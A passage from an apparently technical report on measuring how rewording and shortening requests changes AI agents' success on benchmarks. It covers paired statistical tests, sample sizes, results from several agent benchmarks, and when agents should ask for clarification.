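This follows from p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)². Suppose F₀ is 20%, F₁ is 22% and F₀₁ is 24%. The excess is 0.03, and its square root is about 0.17. So shortening typically shifts the chance of success on a task by around 17 percentage points, up on some tasks and down on others, even if the average barely changes. On a small benchmark, the estimated excess is unstable and can be negative.

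Each comparison should start from the same initial state. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), which tests robots on reworded instructions, records a digital fingerprint of every starting state to confirm this. The study also repeated some baseline runs by accident and used the differences between those duplicates to measure noise. In one condition, the software picked at random from four instructions that included the original, so a quarter of the "reworded" runs used the original wording. The logs made it possible to remove those runs.

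### Five rewrites of one task are not five tasks

A tester with 100 tasks and five shortened versions of each has 500 results, but these carry less information than results from 500 separate tasks. If the calendar tool is confusing, for example, the agent may fail on all five versions of the Dana request. Ordinary formulas for the margin of error assume that the results are independent, so they give a margin that is too narrow.

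Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for related results within a group. His closest example to a rewording test is a benchmark with the same school maths problems in several languages, giving 2,500 questions from 250 original problems. The ordinary standard error was 0.86 points and the clustered one was 1.62, so the 2,500 questions were equivalent to only about 700 independent ones. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one.

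The simplest remedy for a rewording test is to average the results within each task and treat each task as one observation. Another is to resample. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) draws whole questions at random, together with all their paraphrases, and recalculates the result many times to estimate the uncertainty. Jack and colleagues resample groups of related prompts in the same way, which is why their interval is fairly wide despite thousands of runs.

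### What the prompt robustness ratio hides

As a formula, the capped ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use for prompt robustness is

R = min(accuracy on rewrites / accuracy on originals, 1).

An agent that succeeds on 80% of the originals and 76% of the rewrites has a ratio of 76/80, or 0.95. This ratio is easy to understand and can be used to compare agents of different ability, but it leaves out a lot.

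The ratio doesn't show overall gains from rewording, or flips in opposite directions that cancel out. If 15 tasks fail only when shortened and another 15 fail only in the original wording, the ratio is 1, even though the outcome changed on 30 tasks. Agents do sometimes improve after a change that should only make the work harder. When Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor added tools to their agents' toolkits, a few calls that had been wrong became right.

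The cap also makes chance differences look like fragility. Suppose an agent succeeds 75% of the time on every task in every wording, and each version is run once on 100 tasks. In about half of such experiments, the rewrites will score lower by luck, which pulls the ratio below 1. In the other half they will score higher, but the cap holds the ratio at 1. The average ratio is therefore about 0.97 instead of 1. With only 26 tasks, the number of airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues kept, the average would be about 0.94, and five runs of each version would raise it to about 0.97. These figures assume that luck matters equally on every task, which is close to the worst case, and the bias is smaller for steadier agents. A tester can estimate the bias by splitting reruns of the original into two halves and computing the ratio between them.

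The difference in percentage points, with its margin of error and the number of flips in each direction, is more informative than the ratio. A report that includes the ratio should not cap it.

### A four-point drop on 100 tasks

Suppose a tester runs an agent once on each of 100 original requests and once on each shortened version:

| | Shortened succeeds | Shortened fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Original succeeds** | 66 | 14 |
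| **Original fails** | 10 | 10 |

The agent succeeds on 80 originals and 76 shortened versions, a drop of four points. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, asks whether the drop could be luck. It sets aside the 76 tasks with the same outcome on both versions and looks only at the 24 flips. If shortening made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 in 24 tosses is

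p = 2 × P(14 or more heads in 24 tosses) ≈ 0.54.

So if length has no effect, a tester should expect a split like this more than half the time. With 24 flips, the p-value would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold only once the split reached 18 to 6, a drop of 12 points.

The result also does not show that the agent is robust. The standard error of the difference is √(24 − 4²/100) / 100, or 4.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 14 points to a gain of about 6. An unpaired comparison, which ignores that both versions set the same tasks, would give a standard error of 5.9 points. Miller calls the gain in precision from pairing "free" because it requires no extra runs.

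Intervals based on averages can mislead when there are few flips. If four tasks fail only when shortened and none fail only in the original wording, the drop is again four points, and the approximate interval just excludes zero, but the exact test gives p = 0.125. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* reports the same kind of conflict and recommends trusting the exact test.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small p-value does not fix a comparison based on single scores. McNemar's test accounts for chance variation that affects each task separately, but not for something that affects every run of one version, such as the provider updating the model after the original requests have been run. The tester should therefore alternate the versions instead of running them in two batches. Jack and colleagues interleaved their reruns across models for a similar reason.

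### How many tasks a test needs

If a share f of tasks flips and the true drop is d, the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% level is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × (f − d²) / d².

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the drop. With a flip rate of 24% and a four-point drop, n is about 1,170.

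| Tasks that flip | To detect 2 points | To detect 4 points | To detect 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 4,700 | 1,170 | 290 |
| 10% | 1,950 | 480 | 115 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks, and many agent benchmarks have only a few hundred. With 200 tasks and 24% of outcomes flipping, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 9.5 points, and it will miss most smaller ones. Testing a steady agent takes far fewer tasks because fewer of its outcomes flip by chance.

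Software can do these calculations, but the tester has to specify that the results are paired. The Python library *evalci* (2026) has a quick formula for two separate success rates, and the standard formula for that case gives about 1,680 tasks to detect a drop from 80% to 76%. The library also has a simulation option that accounts for the correlation between the two sets of results.

If all the flips are due to chance, repeated runs can replace some of the tasks. Running each version five times on 234 tasks and averaging the results gives about the same precision as single runs on 1,170 tasks. The total number of runs is the same, but the tester has far fewer rewrites to check. If the flips instead occur because the wording helps on some tasks and hurts on others, only more tasks will narrow the uncertainty about the average. The excess of flips between versions over flips between reruns,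 calculated above, shows which case applies. A pilot with two runs of each version on 50 or 100 tasks gives a first estimate of that excess before the tester pays for the full test.

Testing many agents also makes chance findings more likely. Comparing the shortened and lengthened versions with the same-length paraphrase for ten agents takes 20 comparisons. If length had no effect, we would still expect one of the 20 to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. *evalci* includes Holm's correction, which makes the significance threshold stricter as the number of comparisons grows, and applies it to all the comparisons, not just the few chosen for reporting.

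A tester who wants to claim that an agent is robust to length should decide before the runs how large a difference would matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes such limits in advance and compares two samples from the same model, where any difference it finds is a false alarm. If the limit is three points either way, the whole confidence interval has to lie between −3 and +3. The interval in the 100-task example, from −14 to +6, is too wide to support the claim.

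## How rewording affects tool-using agents in general

In published tests, rewording a request lowers an agent's success rate by roughly two to four points on average when the rewrite keeps the task and contains no typing errors. Most of the larger drops come from rewrites that also removed, added or contradicted something. A tester who sees a three-point drop after shortening requests needs to know how much of it rewording alone would have caused. The published tests give only a rough estimate of this because they let length vary freely.

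### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model attempted the 165 tasks in GAIA and 26 verified customer-service tasks from *τ-bench*. The GAIA tasks involve browsing the web, running code and handling files. The researchers reworded the requests in one test, made tools fail at random with a probability of 20% in another, and changed the tools' formats in a third, for instance by renaming parameters or writing dates differently.

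Most models kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or changed format. Rewording separated the models much more clearly, and many still lost accuracy, though the newest generally did modestly better than their predecessors. The difficulty of a GAIA task made no systematic difference. Larger models tended to be more robust, but smaller models were often at least as consistent when given the same request repeatedly. Testers therefore can't assume that a model that is robust to rewording will also vary little when the same request is rerun.

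The *τ-bench* results rest on only 26 original tasks. If an agent solves 20 of them and rewording makes it fail one of those, its ratio falls from 1 to 0.95. On GAIA, an agent that solves 100 tasks and fails one after rewording falls only to 0.99. A faulty rewrite also has more effect in a small set, and some of the printed rewrites change the task. Each benchmark used a single set of surrounding software, so the models could rank differently with another setup.

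The main rewrites also contain typos, so a low ratio could mean that an agent handles misspellings badly but rewording well.

### Five other tests and what they changed

Five benchmarks allow a comparison of different kinds of change. Three of them, from Gupta, from Zhou and colleagues, and from *AgentPerturb*, supplied examples of rewrites earlier in this report. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RUT-Bench, which rewrites cooperative users' requests to imitate difficult users. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds disturbances to existing benchmarks, both on the user's side and in the tools' replies.

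| Test | Change to the request | Average loss | Did it keep the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Paraphrase | 2 points | Nearly always |
| Zhou and colleagues | Two to four typing errors | 8 points | Usually, but some names changed |
| Yang and colleagues | Impatient or hostile tone | 4 points | Usually |
| Yang and colleagues | Missing details | 15 points | Often not |
| Wang and colleagues | Vagueness, contradictions, irrelevant details, changes of topic, probing questions | 7 to 8 points | Often not |
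| Gupta | Paraphrase, distractors and corrections | 6 to 9 points | Uncertain |
| *AgentPerturb* | Missing, redundant or incorrect information, in the request or elsewhere | 7 to 15 points | Varies |

The averages for the first five rows give every model equal weight. The figures in the last row cover changes to procedures, conversation history and tools as well as to requests, so they don't measure sensitivity to user wording alone.

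### Paraphrases and typing errors

Zhou and colleagues come closest to measuring rewording by itself. They tested 21 models on 199 tasks. Each task gave the model one input and required the right tool call in response. All the models were small or mid-sized open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, except OpenAI's o4-mini. Paraphrasing the requests lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on average. Eighteen models did worse, two did better and one scored the same.

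The result for 18 of 21 models is weaker evidence than it seems because all the models were given the same paraphrases, so faulty ones could lower every model's score. A loss of 2.1 points is about four tasks. If 3% of the paraphrases were unsolvable, a model with the average accuracy of 66% would lose two points even if it were not sensitive to rewording. A model judge gave all 50 paraphrases in a sample full marks for equivalence, but finding no faults in a sample of that size is still consistent with a fault rate of nearly 6%.

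o4-mini had the largest drop, from 70.9% on the original tasks to 62.3% on the paraphrases. The drop is within the reported 9.3-point margin of error, but that margin is as wide as it would be if the originals and paraphrases were unrelated tasks. Under McNemar's test, which compares each original with its paraphrase, the drop would be significant unless about a third of the tasks changed between success and failure. One such result among 21 models could still be luck, so o4-mini is worth retesting.

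Typing errors lowered accuracy more than paraphrases did. Every model lost between 3 and 13 points, with an average of 7.7. The prompt for adding errors forbade changes to proper nouns, but in one rewrite a patient became "Jonh" and the doctor became "Dr. Smmith". An agent that copies those names into a hospital booking has followed the request but still fails if the grader checks for the correct spelling. Even so, the gap between 2.1 and 7.7 points suggests that typos could account for much of what Rabanser and colleagues measured.

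### An impatient user

Yang and colleagues wrote 234 tasks in 59 simulated environments, such as booking and finance systems. Each task has one cooperative version and six versions that imitate difficult behaviour. The impatient version is closest to a plain rewording because the rewriting model was told only to add blame or pressure. For the Dana request, it might begin "I shouldn't have to ask for this again" and then repeat the four instructions. The same 12 final states would satisfy it.

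| Model | Cooperative | Impatient | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 37.2% | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.9% | 38.9% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 39.7% | 4.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 41.0% | 36.3% | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5% | 38.0% | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.9% | 40.6% | 1.3 |

The ranking of these models is not very reliable. If a fifth of the tasks switch between pass and fail from one version to the other, the 95% margin of error on one model's loss is nearly six points either way. There is stronger evidence that models do worse with the impatient user, since 18 of the 19 did, although here too they all read the same rewrites, so their results are not independent.

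Yang and colleagues conclude from relative losses that stronger models are more resilient. When the user's tone was impatient, proprietary models lost 11% of their successes, large open models 13% and lightweight models 23%. In percentage points, however, the three groups lost 4.8, 4.8 and 3.8. The lightweight models' relative loss looks large because they solved only 16% of the cooperative requests. Relative loss is a fair measure of the share of solved tasks an agent loses, but it is very unstable when the agent solves few. Studies of request length should report both relative and percentage-point losses.

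The grader may also contribute to the loss. It requires every essential tool call in a permitted order, as well as the correct final state. When a model analysed the failed runs of four agents, the most common error was calling tools in the wrong order, such as changing a record before looking it up. An impatient message could lead an agent to skip the lookup, and the grader would then fail the run even if the record ended up correct.

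Impatience is also fairly rare. In a sample of 1,000 real English conversations with chatbots, GPT-5.4 classified 22.6% as showing one of the six difficult behaviours. Missing information was the most common.

### Solvable is not the same as unchanged

Several of these benchmarks guarantee that a changed task remains solvable, which is a weaker guarantee than task preservation. Suppose a user asks for a 45-minute call with Dana and later adds that an hour would be fine. The task is still solvable, because an agent can pass the original task's grader by booking 45 minutes. But an agent that books an hour fails, even though the user allowed it.

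Wang and colleagues tuned the prompt that generates their disturbances to harm a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. User-side disturbances lowered success by an average of 7 points on τ²-bench, a successor to *τ-bench*, and 8 points on VitaBench, another benchmark of conversations with simulated users. The paper's headline loss of 20.8% also includes disturbances in the tools. They give o3 as an example of a reference agent. If they used o3, the tuning didn't work especially well against it, because o3 lost only two points on τ²-bench, tied for the smallest loss of any model.

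On τ²-bench, contradictions did the most harm, and vague instructions did little. Yang and colleagues found almost the opposite on RUT-Bench, where missing details were by far the most damaging of the six behaviours they tested. A likely reason is that τ²-bench has a simulated user who can answer questions, so an agent can recover from a vague request by asking. RUT-Bench fixes the user's messages in advance, so an agent that asks a good question probably won't get a useful answer.

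Wang and colleagues report that models that reason at length before acting are less robust in most scenarios, because they treat irrelevant details as meaningful and build arguments around them. In their results for user-side disturbances, however, reasoning models lost fewer points than the others (6.8 versus 7.4 on τ²-bench and 7.5 versus 8.2 on VitaBench). Any disadvantage must therefore come from tool-side disturbances.

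Gupta's test covers 20 tasks and two older models. Under the stronger of two levels of rewording, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original descriptions to 88.1%, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. The stronger level adds distractors and mid-task corrections to the paraphrasing, so some of the drop may come from the extra content. Each percentage covers 160 runs, only eight per task, and half of the runs had tool faults. Gemini succeeded on 14 fewer runs with the reworded descriptions, and two rewrites that no agent could solve would account for the whole difference.

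The paper reports losses of 7.5 and 10 points for its two agent designs under rewording, and exactly the same losses under tool faults. This could be a coincidence or a copying mistake, so the figures are weak support for any comparison between rewording and tool faults.

### The newest models in *AgentPerturb*

*AgentPerturb*, from October 2026, tests the most recent models. It runs ten of them on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, and on 25 from Toolathlon, which uses everyday software. Each task has 12 altered versions, each with missing, redundant or incorrect information in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions.

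Averaged over all 12 changes, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6 on APEX-Agents and from 34.0 to 29.7 on Toolathlon. Claude Opus 5 fell from 81.0 to 68.2 and from 32.0 to 28.3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best original score on APEX-Agents, 88.0, but dropped to 47.0. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was weak, and a model's rank on one benchmark barely predicted its rank on the other. Kimi-K3, for example, lost 2.5% of its score on APEX-Agents and 28.1% on Toolathlon.

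Changes to the user's request mattered most on Toolathlon, mainly because removing information from the request did far more damage than any of the other 11 changes. On APEX-Agents, errors in the written procedures did slightly more damage than anything else. This breakdown covers five of the ten models, with one run per version, so it is better evidence about the largest effect than about the order of the rest.

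None of the three user-side changes is a pure rewording. The closest is the "incorrect" change, which is supposed to add typos, unusual capitalisation or a self-correction while keeping every value. But one of the paper's examples changes the branch named in a coding request from "main" to "release", so an agent that edits the release branch has followed the new request correctly. The paper's checking prompt includes a rule to reject any edit that makes a different answer correct, so this example should have failed the check.

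A change can also affect token use, which success rates don't measure. For Hunyuan-3-High, successful runs used 73% more tokens on average after a change, but the median hardly moved because a few very long runs caused the increase. Testers who compare shorter and longer requests should therefore record token use as well as success, and look at more than the median.

### Whether wording or tools matter more

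Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures well but do worse when the wording changes superficially. Which does more harm depends on how severe each test is. In Rabanser and colleagues' test, tools failed a fifth of the time and the agent could try again. Zhou and colleagues made the first tool call fail every time and graded the agent's next turn. Accuracy fell by 17 to 58 points, many times the loss from paraphrases. Wang and colleagues also found tool problems more harmful, with average losses of 22 points on τ²-bench and 10 on VitaBench.

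These results don't support a general ranking of rewording and tool failures, because the two have no common scale. A tester can compare cutting requests by 50% with paraphrasing the same requests at the same length, but any claim that length matters more than tool failures would depend on arbitrary test settings.

### Finding the part that failed

An agent is usually a model inside a larger program, and rewording a request can break other parts of the program even when the model handles the new wording correctly. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (September 2026) gives an example in which new phrasings broke a gate that worked by matching text, but the model handled the same text correctly. A tester who saw only the overall success rate might have blamed the model and replaced it, which would not have fixed the gate.

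Adaptive retrieval systems, in which a component decides for each question whether to search for documents before answering, have a similar weakness. When people rewrote the questions, that decision changed in up to 55% of cases. A score for final answers could hide much of this instability, because the model may answer correctly even without searching.

Bug reports collected by Zhou and colleagues include examples of such failures in working software. In one, a user's misspelling carried over into the name of a tool that didn't exist, and the program crashed. In another, a request to summarise a document went to a tool that searches for passages instead of the one that lists the whole document. The developers fixed the second problem by editing the tools' descriptions, without changing the model.

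The model can still be at fault. Lightweight models in RUT-Bench tended to copy the user's words into tool calls that needed an exact identifier. An agent that does this will pass a different value whenever the wording changes. *AgentPerturb* examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after a change but succeeded without it. In 27, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and in 13, its first visible mistake was to accept a bad value and carry it forward. Most of the 12 changes in that study affect something other than the user's request, but the pattern is relevant to any rewrite that introduces an error.

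Wang and colleagues measured how uncertain models were at each step by the spread of their next-word probabilities. User-side disturbances raised uncertainty at the first step, while tool problems raised it from the middle of the run onwards. The agent's first decisions are therefore a good place to start looking for the cause of a wording effect.

If the program has a separate gate, router or search decision, the tester can also give the original request to the gate and the rewrite to the model, then swap them. If the agent fails only when the gate gets the rewrite, the gate is the problem. This needs repeated runs, like any other comparison, but it can save a team from retraining a model that was working.

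### Does training on varied requests help?

Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce this fragility through training. They started from a published reinforcement learning method that rewards a model for correct tool calls. They kept the code and a 3-billion-parameter model, but replaced about 4,000 ordinary training examples with altered ones. They used 16 types of alteration, including paraphrased requests, typing errors, reworded tool descriptions, duplicate tools and misleading tool names.

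After retraining, accuracy across all the altered test tasks rose from 40.4% to 46.3%. The gains were mostly on tasks with misleading tool information or runtime errors, even though the training contained no runtime errors. The model seems to have learned to try again after a failure, since it was less likely to give up without making another tool call.

The new training did not clearly improve accuracy on reworded requests. The model trained on ordinary examples scored 63.8% on the originals and 64.3% on the paraphrases, so paraphrasing had not lowered its accuracy. After the new training, the scores were 64.3% and 65.3%. On requests with typing errors, accuracy rose from 56.3% to 60.3%, a difference of eight tasks, which could be chance. A second version, trained on half ordinary and half altered examples, scored 62.3% on paraphrases and 57.3% on requests with typing errors.

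This is a weak test of whether varied wording helps, because only about one training example in 16 was a paraphrased request and the starting model was already stable. A fairer test would start with an agent that loses several points to rewording and train it mostly on reworded requests. Another experiment suggests that training should include the specific kind of change the agent has to handle. Training on altered requests and extra tools raised accuracy on misleading tool information from 18.8% to 23.0%, but including misleading tool information in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%. If the same is true of length, training on general paraphrases will help an agent handle terse requests less than training on terse requests will.

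### Rewording in security tests

Security researchers use rewording to check their measurements. If every run of an attack on an agent uses the same phrasing, the success rate may reflect that phrasing more than the agent. Repeating the test with other wordings of the same request shows how much the rate varies. If a low rate rises under a new phrasing, the first test made the agent look safer than it is. A high rate that holds for only one phrasing may point to a narrow weakness.

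## What happens when requests are shortened

The effect of shortening a request depends mostly on which information is removed. Agents succeed about as often when step-by-step guidance is left out. Coding agents lose several points when a bug report no longer states the behaviour the user wants, and success can fall by half when a request loses details that only the user can supply. There is least evidence about shortened requests that keep everything the task needs. The closest test is by De Zarzà and colleagues, who shortened written science problems rather than requests for agents.

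### Removing step-by-step guidance

GraceBench, the phone benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, shortens its detailed instructions by removing the step-by-step guidance while keeping the task the same. A detailed version of the Dana request would include steps such as opening the calendar, tapping the Thursday entry and pressing the edit button. Removing those steps would not change the 12 acceptable final states.

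Eleven models attempted the 169 tasks once with each version, which gives 1,859 matched pairs. The agents succeeded 639 times with the detailed instructions and 655 times with the concise ones, a gain of 0.9 percentage points (95% interval −1.9 to +3.7). For these models and tasks, dropping the steps probably lowers the average success rate by no more than about two points, and it may not lower it at all. The added steps in *GUI vs. CLI* also made little difference to success.

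The detailed and concise versions had different outcomes in 24% of the pairs. Only the detailed version succeeded in 213 pairs and only the concise one in 229, so these differences mostly cancel out in the average. Each agent ran each version only once, so it is impossible to tell how many of the differences were due to chance. The same problem affects the results for single models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 10.1 points with the concise instructions, the largest change among the eleven models, while GUI-Owl-1.5 gained 7.1. If about a quarter of DeepSeek's pairs had different outcomes, a loss of that size would be statistically significant for one model tested alone, but not after correcting for testing eleven.

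The concise instructions changed how the agents worked. Zhang and colleagues mapped each app as a network of screens and marked which moves between screens each task requires. With concise instructions, the share of required moves that agents completed fell by 3.0 points, and the share of steps that strayed from the valid routes rose by 5.2 points. Both intervals exclude zero. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 63.9% of the tasks with either version, but it completed only 62.6% of the required moves with concise instructions, compared with 73.9% with detailed ones. Grading the route instead of the result would therefore show an 11-point effect for that agent. Some of this change is expected, because only the detailed instructions told the agents which route to take.

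Detours could still matter on longer tasks. The drop in required moves was 5.0 points when the reference path had more than six steps and 0.8 points when it was shorter, although the study didn't test this difference. Agents could take at most 15 actions, so an agent that takes detours on a long task may run out of actions.

### Shortening a skill document

Agents also receive guidance that the user doesn't write, such as skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads for a particular type of task. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, Xu and Wu (2026) shortened the skills for 40 tasks without changing the task descriptions. GPT-5.4 mini attempted each task three times with each version of the skills.

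| Version of the skill | Tokens | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,550 | 42.5% | 30.8–54.2% |
| Shortened by a program that keeps some of the original sentences | 3,566 | 44.2% | 32.5–56.7% |
| Rewritten by a model as plain text | 2,785 | 37.5% | 25.0–50.0% |
| Rewritten by a model as headed sections | 2,981 | 29.2% | 17.5–41.7% |
| No skill | 0 | 26.7% | 15.8–38.3% |

Xu and Wu conclude that deleting sentences is safe and that rewriting does harm, but their evidence is suggestive at best. In a task-by-task comparison, the version with headed sections scored 13.3 points below the original, with a p-value of 0.08 after Holm's correction. No other effect of shortening was closer to significance. The program that deleted sentences removed only 22% of the text, while the two rewrites removed 34% and 39%, so the amount of text lost could explain part of the gap. But the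 longer rewrite scored lower than the shorter one, and if that difference is real, the amount of text lost can't explain the whole gap.

These are documents of several thousand tokens, so the success rates don't carry over to a 22-word request. But a tester can adapt the design as a control by making a second shortened version, only deleting words from the original, and comparing results on it with results on the model's version. If agents do worse only on the model's version, the rewriting is a more likely cause than the length.

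Shortening the skills didn't save money either, and every shortened version cost slightly more per task than the original. There was little to save because a skill is a small part of what an agent reads over a whole run, and the provider charged its lower rate for repeated text on 95% of the input. A user's request is even smaller, so shortening it can noticeably change the bill only if it changes how much work the agent does.

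### Removing part of what the user wants

Programmers who write short requests to coding agents tend to leave out content as well as words. Garg, Steenhoek and Huang imitated this in *Saving SWE-Bench* by rewriting existing coding tasks to resemble real developers' messages. *RealSWE* points out that those rewrites change several properties of a request at once, which makes it hard to trace a lower score to any one of them. It varies content and style separately.

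It sorts the content of a bug report into five kinds: the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the problem, the software environment, and anything else. For a feature request, the kinds are the feature, the motivation, and anything else. Among 718 requests that programmers typed at the start of a session, 88% gave only the problem or feature, alone or with minor context such as a link or a date, compared with 7% in two SWE-bench benchmarks. The shares that gave the problem or feature without even minor context were 64.2% and 2.5%. Only 5.4% of the real bug reports gave the desired behaviour, compared with 73.5% in the benchmarks.

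The real requests contained little detail but were not especially short. They averaged 1,427 characters, compared with averages of 1,672 to 2,776 for four coding benchmarks. Length is therefore a poor guide to how much information a request contains.

The benchmark has 381 task families, each with one task, one set of tests and several versions of the request. Seven models ran three times on the original requests and three times on versions that matched the mix of content and style in real requests. All seven scored lower on the realistic versions, by 4.0 to 8.0 points, with an average drop of 6.4. The drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for features. Six models also cost more to run on the sparser requests, probably because they had to explore more.

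Four of the models then ran on versions of the requests with one kind of content removed at a time. Each row of this table gives the average change in success, in percentage points, from the row before it. The first row compares the rewritten requests with the originals.

| Change to the request | Bug fixes | Feature requests |
|---|---|---|
| Casual, imperative style with all the content kept | 0.0 | −1.8 |
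| Minor context removed, and for bugs also the environment and reproduction steps | −1.8 | +0.7 |
| Desired behaviour removed (bugs) or motivation removed (features) | −8.0 | −3.4 |

None of the changes in the first row was statistically significant for any model, but removing the desired behaviour from the request caused a significant loss for all four. For bugs, agents also scored 3.8 to 6.1 points higher when given the problem and the desired behaviour than when given the problem and minor context, such as a link or a date.

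These results come from capable models that were not the strongest of their time, and *RealSWE* notes that stronger ones might behave differently.

### Why the phone and coding results can both be right

Concise instructions made no clear difference on phone tasks, but coding agents scored 6.4 points lower on sparse requests. These results are compatible because GraceBench removed directions for reaching the goal and kept the goal and its constraints, while *RealSWE* removed part of the goal. The style comparison in *RealSWE* supports this explanation, since success barely changed when only the wording did. Phone tasks and code repairs differ in many other ways, so comparing the two studies can't show exactly how much each kind of content affects success.

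Part of the coding loss may also come from the grader. One bug report in *RealSWE* reads "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", followed by the warning text. An agent could remove the error by treating two terms that differ only in capital letters as separate entries, or by merging them without a warning, but tests written for the original repair may accept only one of these fixes. When a shortened request omits the desired behaviour, more outcomes satisfy the request, but the tests are as narrow as before.

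This is more likely for tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which make up at least two fifths of the 381 tasks. These tasks come with a list of requirements that specifies the behaviour their tests check. *RealSWE* merged the list into the original request before dividing the text into kinds of content, and for bugs much of it presumably ended up under desired behaviour. Removing that part would then remove details that the tests check. The success rates alone can't separate agents that failed to repair the bug from agents that repaired it in another reasonable way.

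### The case for testing realistic requests anyway

Someone choosing a coding agent may not care whether a rewrite preserves the task. If most programmers describe only the problem, an agent that works out the desired behaviour from the code is more useful than one that needs it stated, and a benchmark of complete requests does not show this difference. Sparse requests changed the ranking in *RealSWE*, where MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second and overtook a model that cost about two and a half times as much per task.

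This is a good argument for running such a test, but the test measures how well an agent guesses what the user left unsaid, so it can't show that the agent handles short wording badly. The realism is also limited because the 718 requests are only the first messages of their sessions. Real users can add details later, while the benchmark's agents received nothing more. Before counting, the researchers had also removed requests that the programmer hadn't written, including 523 plans, out of 1,589 candidates, that were drafted by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Excluding these plans makes sense in a study of how people write, but they made up about a third of the requests that reached these agents.

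Both tests can use the same tasks, with each request shortened in two ways. One version keeps all the necessary information and measures how terse wording affects the agent. The other leaves out what users usually leave out and measures how well the agent guesses it. The tester should report the two scores separately, because an average would not show whether failures came from the agent's weaknesses or from information missing in the request.

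### Removing details the agent can't do without

Pu and colleagues deleted details that agents needed. On the tool-use tasks in their study, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of tasks at least once in three attempts when given the full request, 60.5% when one detail was missing and 38.7% when two were missing. The other four models also did worse with two details missing than with one.

The size of these drops depends partly on how the researchers selected tasks and requests. They kept only tasks that their reference models could solve, and they chose half of the altered tool-use requests because agents had failed on every trial. The drops therefore show how much damage a missing detail can do, but they don't estimate the effect of ordinary shortening.

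The ranking of agents changed when they could ask a simulated user questions. On coding requests with details removed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 79% and GPT-5.2 scored 69% when neither could ask. When they could, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs and its score rose to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its runs and stayed at 79%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Look it up, ask, or assume and say so

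An agent that receives an underspecified request should usually look for the missing details first, for example in the user's calendar or code, because asking about something it could look up wastes the user's time. If it can't find them, it has to either ask or make an assumption and report it afterwards.

A prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a rule for when the agent should ask for clarification. The agent considers whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option or probably has a specific preference that the request doesn't mention. It scores this uncertainty from 0 to 1 and must ask if the score reaches a set threshold.

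Three shortened versions of the Dana request call for three different responses:

| Shortened request | Best response | Result under the original's final-state grader |
|---|---|---|
| "Move my Dana call to Friday morning, notifying nobody else." | Look up the day, time and duration | Passes if the agent finds the right call |
| "Move my Dana call, notifying nobody else." | Ask for the new time | Fails if nobody answers |
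| "Move my Dana call to Friday, notifying nobody else." | Pick a free slot and tell the user which | Passes only if the slot is in the morning |

The consequences of a wrong guess also matter. The agent can move a calendar entry again, but it can't recall a message to Lee. *Ambig-SWE*, a study of coding agents, lists poor results, safety risks from misused tools and wasted computation as dangers of unwarranted assumptions. Pu and colleagues list the drawbacks of asking the user, which are the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the user's loss of trust in an agent that asks too much.

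Agents ask fewer questions when they are told that the user is busy. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, and in others that the user was a busy executive. It asked 266 questions over 300 runs in the first case and 124 in the second. Questions raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive, so about half as many questions gave roughly two thirds of the benefit. A tester who compares request lengths must therefore describe the user's availability in the same words every time.

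*Ambig-SWE* divides the skill of handling an incomplete request into noticing that something is missing, asking a well-targeted question and using the answer. Agents seem to be weak at noticing. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents often fail to ask necessary questions when the model alone decides whether to ask. *Ask or Assume* (2026) used one part of the system to detect missing information and another to write code. On an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 61.2% with a single agent to 69.4%, close to what agents achieve with full instructions.

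What an agent asks about also matters. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 112 programming issues that experts had marked as badly underspecified. Only 12% of them lacked reproduction steps, and 3% lacked version or environment details. This is consistent with *RealSWE*, where removing those details had little effect. An agent that routinely asks which version the user is running will seldom learn what it needs.

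### How a grader should treat a question

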